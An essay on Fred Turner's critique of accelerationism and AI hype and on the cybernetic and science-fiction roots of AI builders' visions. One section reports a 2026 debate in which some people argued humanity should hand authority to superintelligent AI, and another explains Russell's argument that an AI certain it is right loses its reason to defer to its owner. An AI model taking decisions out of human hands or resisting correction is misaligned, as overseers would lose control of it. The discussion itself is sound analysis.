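Turner (2016), in *On Accelerationism*, reviewed three books about the idea that speeding up technology and capitalism, instead of resisting them, will lead to a better society. He gave most space to *Inventing the Future*, in which the British theorists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argue for a left-wing version of this idea. They want full automation, a shorter working week and a universal income. Turner liked the universal income, and he agreed with them that movements such as Occupy had changed public debate without changing much else.

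Turner was troubled by their admiration for Cybersyn, a computerised system for managing Chile's economy that Salvador Allende's socialist government partly built in the early 1970s. Its control room looked like the bridge of the starship in Star Trek, and leaders were to sit there, watch information arrive from around the country and act on it. "Who will sit in the armchairs of command?" Turner asked. He also asked how everyone else would answer back. They might end up like Uber drivers, communicating with those in power only through the data their work produces. Had the system survived the military coup of September 1973, the generals would have taken over the chairs. Putting an AI system in the chair would not remove the problem, because somebody would still have to set the system's goals and be able to change them.

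Srnicek and Williams can be partly defended against Turner's criticism, because they don't expect machines to produce a good society unaided. They want the left to build a counterpart to the Mont Pelerin Society, the network of economists that Friedrich Hayek first convened in 1947, and to spread its own picture of the future. That is a political programme, even if it says too little about who would govern. Turner's criticism better fits another group in his essay, Nick Land and his colleagues at the University of Warwick, who in the 1990s celebrated the Internet as a place where people could leave their bodies and politics behind.

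By 2025 Turner had widened the argument, telling Sun that accelerationism is an attitude that appears whenever a powerful new technology does. Its believers disagree about where history is going. Kevin Kelly expects it to lead towards God, while some expect a technological singularity and others simply a better society. Turner thinks they are all wrong to assume history has a destination, and points out that the belief is profitable for people who sell the technology.

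One can accept this and still think that technology has a direction. Inventions make other inventions possible, and competition pushes companies and armies to adopt whatever works. Turner himself gave Sun an example. His former student Daniel Akselrad studied digital interfaces on the battlefield and found that they sped up decisions so much that a soldier could fire before he had fully thought about it. An army that slows its systems down for this reason may be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. This pressure doesn't make the result good, so it doesn't justify accelerationism. But it is a problem for Turner's advice to improve things locally and in person, because a local group can do little about competition between armies.

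Turner's view of accelerationist politics also hardened. In 2016 he wrote that the dream of speed could "just as easily open the road to fascism as to democracy", and he cited the Italian Futurists, who loved fast cars and supported Mussolini. In 2025 he called accelerationism nihilistic "all the way down". The earlier claim is easier to defend, because enthusiasm for machines accompanied fascism among the Futurists but not in the work of Srnicek and Williams, who advocate a universal income.

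### AI as a computerization movement

Turner also objects to how much attention AI receives. He borrows the idea of "computerization movements" from a 1990s article by Rob Kling and Suzanne Iacono. In his summary, such a movement forms around a new technology and asserts the technology's importance. Critics can belong to the movement too, because warning about a technology also puts it at the centre of discussion. Turner would rather people discussed military and economic policy, the distribution of resources and the future of democracy.

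Turner's evidence is that the people promoting AI as central mostly work in AI or related industries, while shoe manufacturers complain about tariffs and Chinese labour. He also thinks makers of new devices attach them to stories that powerful institutions already believe. For example, a senator who knows nothing about language models understands an appeal to defend America against communist China. Sun had a similar worry about warnings of human extinction, which can outweigh every other concern. Neither thinks the industry's leaders must be lying. Turner described an ideology as a system of beliefs that people inhabit, and agreed that self-interest and sincerity are very hard to separate here.

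Even if all this is true, AI may be as important as the movement says. Movements also formed around personal computers and the Internet, which both turned out to matter a great deal. If critics count as members, nearly every widely discussed technology will have a movement, so we can't use the existence of one to identify which technologies are overrated. We can't use a financial bubble to do so either. Iyer (2026), in *‘Real 2008 vibes’*, reports a talk at Stanford that November by Paulina Borsook, a former Wired writer whom Turner introduced. Borsook said that AI companies were investing heavily in one another and compared the boom to 2008. She may be right, but the Internet kept growing after the dot-com companies crashed in 2000.

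### Testing his low estimate

Turner told Sun that AI was "a whole lot less important than people think it is", and that he would think so until it became "a lot more effective". He had seen earlier predictions fail. In the early 1960s people feared that automation would put whole generations out of work, and in the 1990s enthusiasts expected online collaboration to replace factories. He called AI an extension of search and, to some degree, of social media, and rated it about as good as Wikipedia, or "about 70% good". He found it useful for rewriting his prose in what he called the "middle mind", a style suited to Time magazine, but he wouldn't use it to interpret a historical text.

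AI has become much more effective since then. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, as judged by evaluators. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, a few months after Turner's interview, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2, run at a high-effort setting, had reached 41.3%. Later that month, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib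 communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Turner didn't say how much more effective AI would have to become, but these results meet his condition on any ordinary reading. By his own standard, he should give up the low estimate. The proof also counts against his picture of AI as a middle mind or a kind of search engine, because nobody had written a proof for Claude to find or paraphrase.

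The evidence bears differently on his statement that general intelligence is a fantasy. He told CAPTivated that AI could be very good at drug development, some computational problems and some code, and that list could be stretched to include a proof. The freelance projects are harder to reconcile with his view because they test paid work directly. They also partly answer his complaint that nobody says what general intelligence is, by specifying one part of it. Even so, the best model fails on more than half of them, and the index leaves out work that requires a body, such as nursing or cooking.

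Turner could still argue that effective tools sometimes change society slowly. Neither result measures lost jobs or lower wages, and the 1960s fears about employment were wrong even though the machines worked. But the argument about slow change would be new, because the condition he gave Sun was about effectiveness.

The results also weaken his claim that AI distracts people from more pressing problems. His list of those problems included economic policy and the distribution of resources, and if software can complete two-fifths of a set of freelance projects, a discussion of either has to include AI. The results don't affect his suspicion of the companies' motives or his view that technology has no destination. They also don't show that a person is only information, since Claude could help prove a theorem whether or not it resembles a person in any other way. His argument about politics matters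 more now than it did in 2025, because somebody has to decide what happens to the freelancers and who gets the money they used to earn.

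## Does this history explain today's AI visions?

Turner could be wrong about how important AI is and still be right about where its builders got their hopes. But *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* stops in the late 1990s, so extending its story to today's AI companies is a new claim that needs its own evidence.

### What a claim of descent needs

To show that one person's idea descends from another's, a historian needs evidence that the later person could have encountered it, such as a book they read or a magazine that published both people. The ideas must also share details that people would be unlikely to come up with separately. If two pupils both write that 7 × 8 is 59, one probably copied from the other, whereas they could both write 56 simply because they had learned their tables. The historian also has to rule out better explanations. For example, two founders may both praise decentralisation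 because they read Brand, or because they dislike the same regulator.

Even if we can prove where an idea came from, that doesn't show it is false. Wiener's way of separating signals from noise came out of research on aiming guns, and it works just as well for engineers who oppose weapons research. An idea's origin matters when it is someone's only reason for believing the idea. A founder who thinks networks spread power only because he read it in Wired should be less confident once he learns that the magazine's editors were guessing. Their guesswork wouldn't matter to a founder who had studied what networks do.

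### The methods came by another route

Turner's history traces the origins of ideas about what technology means for society. AI's technical methods also go back to Wiener's circle, but they did not come through the communes.

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a kind of switch that adds up the signals it receives and fires if the total reaches a threshold. If it has two inputs, it fires only when both are on if the threshold is two, and when either is on if the threshold is one. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these units could carry out logical operations. Pitts came to MIT to work with Wiener, and both men attended the Princeton meeting of 1943–44. McCulloch later chaired the Macy conferences in New York, where Wiener and von Neumann met Mead and Bateson.

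These early networks couldn't learn. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, which changes the weight it gives to each input whenever it makes a mistake. If x is an input, w its weight, y the machine's answer and t the correct answer, the rule is

new w = old w + η(t − y)x

where η sets the size of the correction. This is feedback in Wiener's sense. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to pass such corrections back through many layers, and engineers still train language models on this principle. If they set the step too large, the error can swing more widely each time, as the temperature did in the room with k = 2.2.

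John McCarthy, then a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a workshop held there in 1956. He later wrote that one of his reasons was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'", whose concentration on analog feedback he thought misguided. He also didn't want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. For decades, much of the field followed McCarthy in writing programs that reasoned with symbols. Neural networks, which owe more to McCulloch and Pitts, have since overtaken those programs, but the field still uses McCarthy's name.

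A programmer can learn all of this from a textbook without picking up any view of society, so evidence of cultural influence has to come from what AI's builders write about the future.

### Amodei and the cybernetic meadow

In 2024, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what might go right with AI. He took the title from a poem Richard Brautigan wrote in January 1967 while poet in residence at the California Institute of Technology. Brautigan imagines a "cybernetic meadow" and then a "cybernetic ecology", where machines watch over people who no longer have to work and have rejoined the other animals. The Diggers, an activist theatre group in San Francisco, printed the poem and gave it away. Readers still disagree about whether Brautigan meant it ironically.

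In *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, the historian Theodore Roszak admired how the poem joined "reversionary and technophiliac values" (a wish to return to nature and a love of machines). He also described Loving Grace Cybernetics, a company named after the poem. The company launched Community Memory, a project to run an electronic bulletin board on free computer terminals in public places such as a Berkeley record shop.

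Turner discusses the poem at the end of his first chapter, so Amodei has borrowed directly from the world Turner describes. But Amodei may have borrowed only the title. His only reference to the poem is a footnote with a link. He also complains that people who discuss radical AI futures often sound like science fiction, and he thinks describing practical technological goals in religious terms is dangerous.

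Amodei's politics differ greatly from Brand's, because his plan depends on the states and armies that the New Communalists wanted to leave behind. He expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he sees "no strong reason" to expect the same for democracy and peace, because people on both sides of a conflict can use AI and it will probably improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to secure the supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries and build military superiority. The coalition would then offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support it.

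Amodei is more hopeful about what would follow if the democracies kept their lead. Healthier and better-educated people might demand more say in government, and dissidents could carry an AI adviser that no dictator could block. In democracies, AI could help people claim the benefits they are owed. It could also make courts more impartial, though he isn't proposing to replace judges. Many people in the 1990s also expected free information to weaken dictators. Amodei knows this didn't happen as expected, and he mentions theories that the Internet may have helped authoritarian governments instead.

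The end of the essay is closest to what Turner criticises, because it expresses the belief in a destination that he rejects. Amodei argues that ordinary intuitions about fairness and cooperation lead, step by step, to democracy and the rule of law. He writes that humanity "was already headed" there and that AI could get it there sooner. But he illustrates this with *The Player of Games*, Iain M. Banks's novel about a rich and peaceful society called the Culture, so science fiction is at least as likely a source for this belief as the Whole Earth network.

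### Andreessen's patron saints

Better evidence comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who helped write the first popular web browser. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) ends with 56 names that he calls the "patron saints" of his outlook. The list includes Brand, Kevin Kelly, Buckminster Fuller and Louis Rossetto, who co-founded Wired, but not Wiener or Bateson. Three others on the list also appear in Turner's book: von Neumann, the pro-market writer George Gilder, and Doug Engelbart, whose famous 1968 demonstration of interactive computing Brand helped to film.

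The text also resembles the ideas Turner describes. Andreessen calls companies and networks "cybernetic systems" and borrows Fuller's word "ephemeralization" for doing more with less. He describes his outlook as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and Fuller similarly expected good design to make party politics irrelevant.

But the list includes at least 18 economists, and their ideas explain the manifesto's politics better than Brand's do. Andreessen's case for decentralisation comes from Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners can't gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. Andreessen writes that markets prevent monopolies and cartels, but Wiener expected market participants to form coalitions. Andreessen uses Wiener's vocabulary without much of his reasoning. He wants to put intelligence and energy in a "positive feedback loop" and drive both to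 infinity. Positive feedback amplifies a change, whereas Wiener's devices used feedback to correct errors. An engineer who found positive feedback in a steering system would try to remove it.

Turner compares accelerationists with the Futurists who backed Mussolini. Andreessen declares his belief in accelerationism and paraphrases the Futurists' manifesto, and his list also includes their founder, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, and Nick Land. This shows that Turner's comparison was not far-fetched, though it doesn't make Andreessen a fascist, and he names authoritarianism among his enemies.

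### Who should decide?

In November 2026 AI executives argued publicly about whether people should let AI make decisions for them. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, it is irrational not to let it. She quoted Amodei saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", though he had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both argued for human control without naming Anthropic.

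Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished AI governing a society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

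Amodei's 2024 essay mostly supports the denial. Mills cites a passage in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to what the systems think is worth rewarding. Amodei offered this as one of several possible economies, all with "tons of possible problems", and wrote elsewhere in the essay that governments should not turn their economic policy over to AI. But he also imagined "AI finance ministers and central bankers" speeding up growth in poor countries. Banks's Culture is another awkward example for him because machines run most of its affairs, though he praises its values and doesn't mention its government.

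The distinction between tasks and government is useful but hard to apply. An AI system that decides which hospital patients get a scarce treatment is completing a task, but it is also deciding who gets what, which is how Turner defines politics. The employees in this dispute argued that authority should go to whoever makes the best decisions, an argument people have long used for rule by experts. Nobody in the dispute argued that a network would regulate itself, as the New Communalists might have.

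### Wiener's warnings

Wiener himself had doubts about handing decisions to machines, beginning with weapons. After the war, an engineer at Boeing asked him for a copy of the report on prediction that officials had classified, to use in work on guided missiles. Wiener refused in a letter that The Atlantic Monthly printed in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that he would publish nothing more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", and he stayed out of military research from then on. In 1949 he also warned Walter Reuther, the leader of the car workers' union, that automatic factories could put huge numbers of people out of work.

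In 1960 Wiener published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in the journal Science. A draughts program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM had learned to beat him, and Wiener took this as proof that a machine can go beyond what its designer foresees. If a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in before it has finished, he argued, people had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. His example was "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

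Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will of its own. But he missed the danger Wiener described, because the paw does exactly what the couple ask. A machine without a will can still do harm if somebody gives it the wrong goal. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), his last book, Wiener also warned that some people who use such machines, whom he called gadget worshippers, want a machine to decide so that nobody can blame them for the result. That motive is a reason to distrust some choices to let a machine decide, even when the machine decides well.

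Writers on AI risk often quote the 1960 article. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues opened a 2016 paper with its sentence about purpose and called it one of the earliest explanations of the problem. Russell quoted it again in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he proposes building machines that are unsure what people want. Suppose such a machine thinks an action has a 60% chance of helping its owner by 10 points and a 40% chance of doing 10 points of harm. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine first lets the owner decide, and the owner blocks the action whenever it would do harm, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore does better by leaving the owner in control. This advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain it is right, and it shrinks if the owner judges badly or if, as Wiener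 originally worried, there is no time to ask.

These quotations prove that Russell and his colleagues read Wiener, but not that they got the worry from him, since the same mistake already appears in the Greek myth of King Midas. Still, the link from Wiener to Russell is at least as well documented as the one from Brautigan to Amodei, and the resemblance is closer. People who fear AI can trace their views to cybernetics as fairly as people who put their hopes in it.

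### Two other family trees

The Harvard historian Jill Lepore describes different origins in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). She defined the "Artificial State" in an August 2026 interview with Kane, *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*, as both a fantasy and something people are now building, in which machines owned by corporations govern people without their consent. *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* (Hedges, 2026) introduces her book as tracing today's technology leaders to science fiction, comic books and the technocracy movement. In the 1930s the technocrats wanted engineers to replace politicians and to plan production by measuring energy instead of prices.

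The ancestry Lepore proposes explains the wish for rule by experts better than Turner's does. The technocrats said openly that engineers should govern, whereas Turner has to explain how people who disliked hierarchy came to accept it. Her evidence that these ideas reached today's tech leaders is uneven. She told Hedges that Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Andreessen and Altman all speak fondly of their boyhood reading, and that Jeff Bezos gave a high-school graduation speech about Star Trek. But millions of children loved the same stories and never wanted to replace a government. Musk's grandfather Joshua Haldeman helped lead the technocracy movement in Canada, but he died when Musk was two.

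The two histories also overlap. Lepore told Kane that the libertarianism of the 1990s shaped the Internet, then social media and now AI. She gave "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" as her example, and John Perry Barlow, who wrote it, was a member of the WELL. Brand's boyhood also resembled the ones Lepore describes. Turner reports that Brand's mother was a "space fanatic" and that Brand still kept his childhood copy of *The Conquest of Space* in his office.

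Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) begins with people much closer to the AI companies. According to Farrell's (2025) summary in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the Singularity in the 1990s. This is the point at which machines smarter than people start to build still smarter ones. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in the 2000s. It spread among transhumanists, who hope to overcome the limits of the human body, and rationalists, who try to improve human reasoning, and it appealed to longtermists, who give great weight to people in the distant future. Farrell writes that rationalists and longtermists founded OpenAI, and that some of its staff later left to found Anthropic. He probably makes the founders sound more alike than they were, but the direct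 links between these communities and the companies are well documented.

Of the three accounts, Becker's therefore best explains what is peculiar to AI. Neither Brand's circle nor the technocrats expected computers to end death or kill everyone. Amodei's forecast that AI could double the human lifespan and Yudkowsky's fear of extinction both make sense as products of the world Becker describes. Turner's history better explains older, vaguer beliefs, such as the idea that entrepreneurs with new tools do more good than governments.

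The Whole Earth network had a part even in Becker's history, whose central idea is the Singularity. Vinge presented his essay on the Singularity at a NASA-sponsored conference in 1993, tracing the idea back to von Neumann. Whole Earth Review, the successor to Brand's CoEvolution Quarterly, printed a version that winter. Vinge had other ways of reaching readers, so the magazine wasn't solely responsible for spreading the idea.

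### Facts that fit badly

AI has so far required centralisation, the opposite of what Negroponte predicted in the 1990s. Farrell describes companies spending enormous sums on specialised chips and training runs, which they could afford only with commercial backers. Amodei's best-known image is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of one model running on machines that one company could own. In a footnote to his essay, he reports an objection from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who suggested that firms such as Walmart and Uber may come to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. That would weaken Hayek's argument against central planning.

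Turner attributes the founders' turn to hierarchy mostly to money and voting shares, neither of which came from the communes. The cost of computing is an even simpler explanation, because a company that needs a vast data centre will build one regardless of what its founders read when they were young.

AI companies have also asked governments to regulate them, which Wired's influence would not lead us to expect. They haven't always meant it. All the technology executives at a 2023 Senate meeting raised their hands in support of regulation, but Fortune (2023) noted that industry leaders soon warned it would stifle innovation. By September 2026 the requests had become more urgent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who felt unable to slow down safely on their own and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain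 everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

A company may want rules for reasons that don't come from the Whole Earth Catalog. The rules may burden its smaller rivals, or they may let it be careful without losing ground to less careful competitors. Its leaders may also believe, as Yudkowsky does, that the technology could kill everyone.
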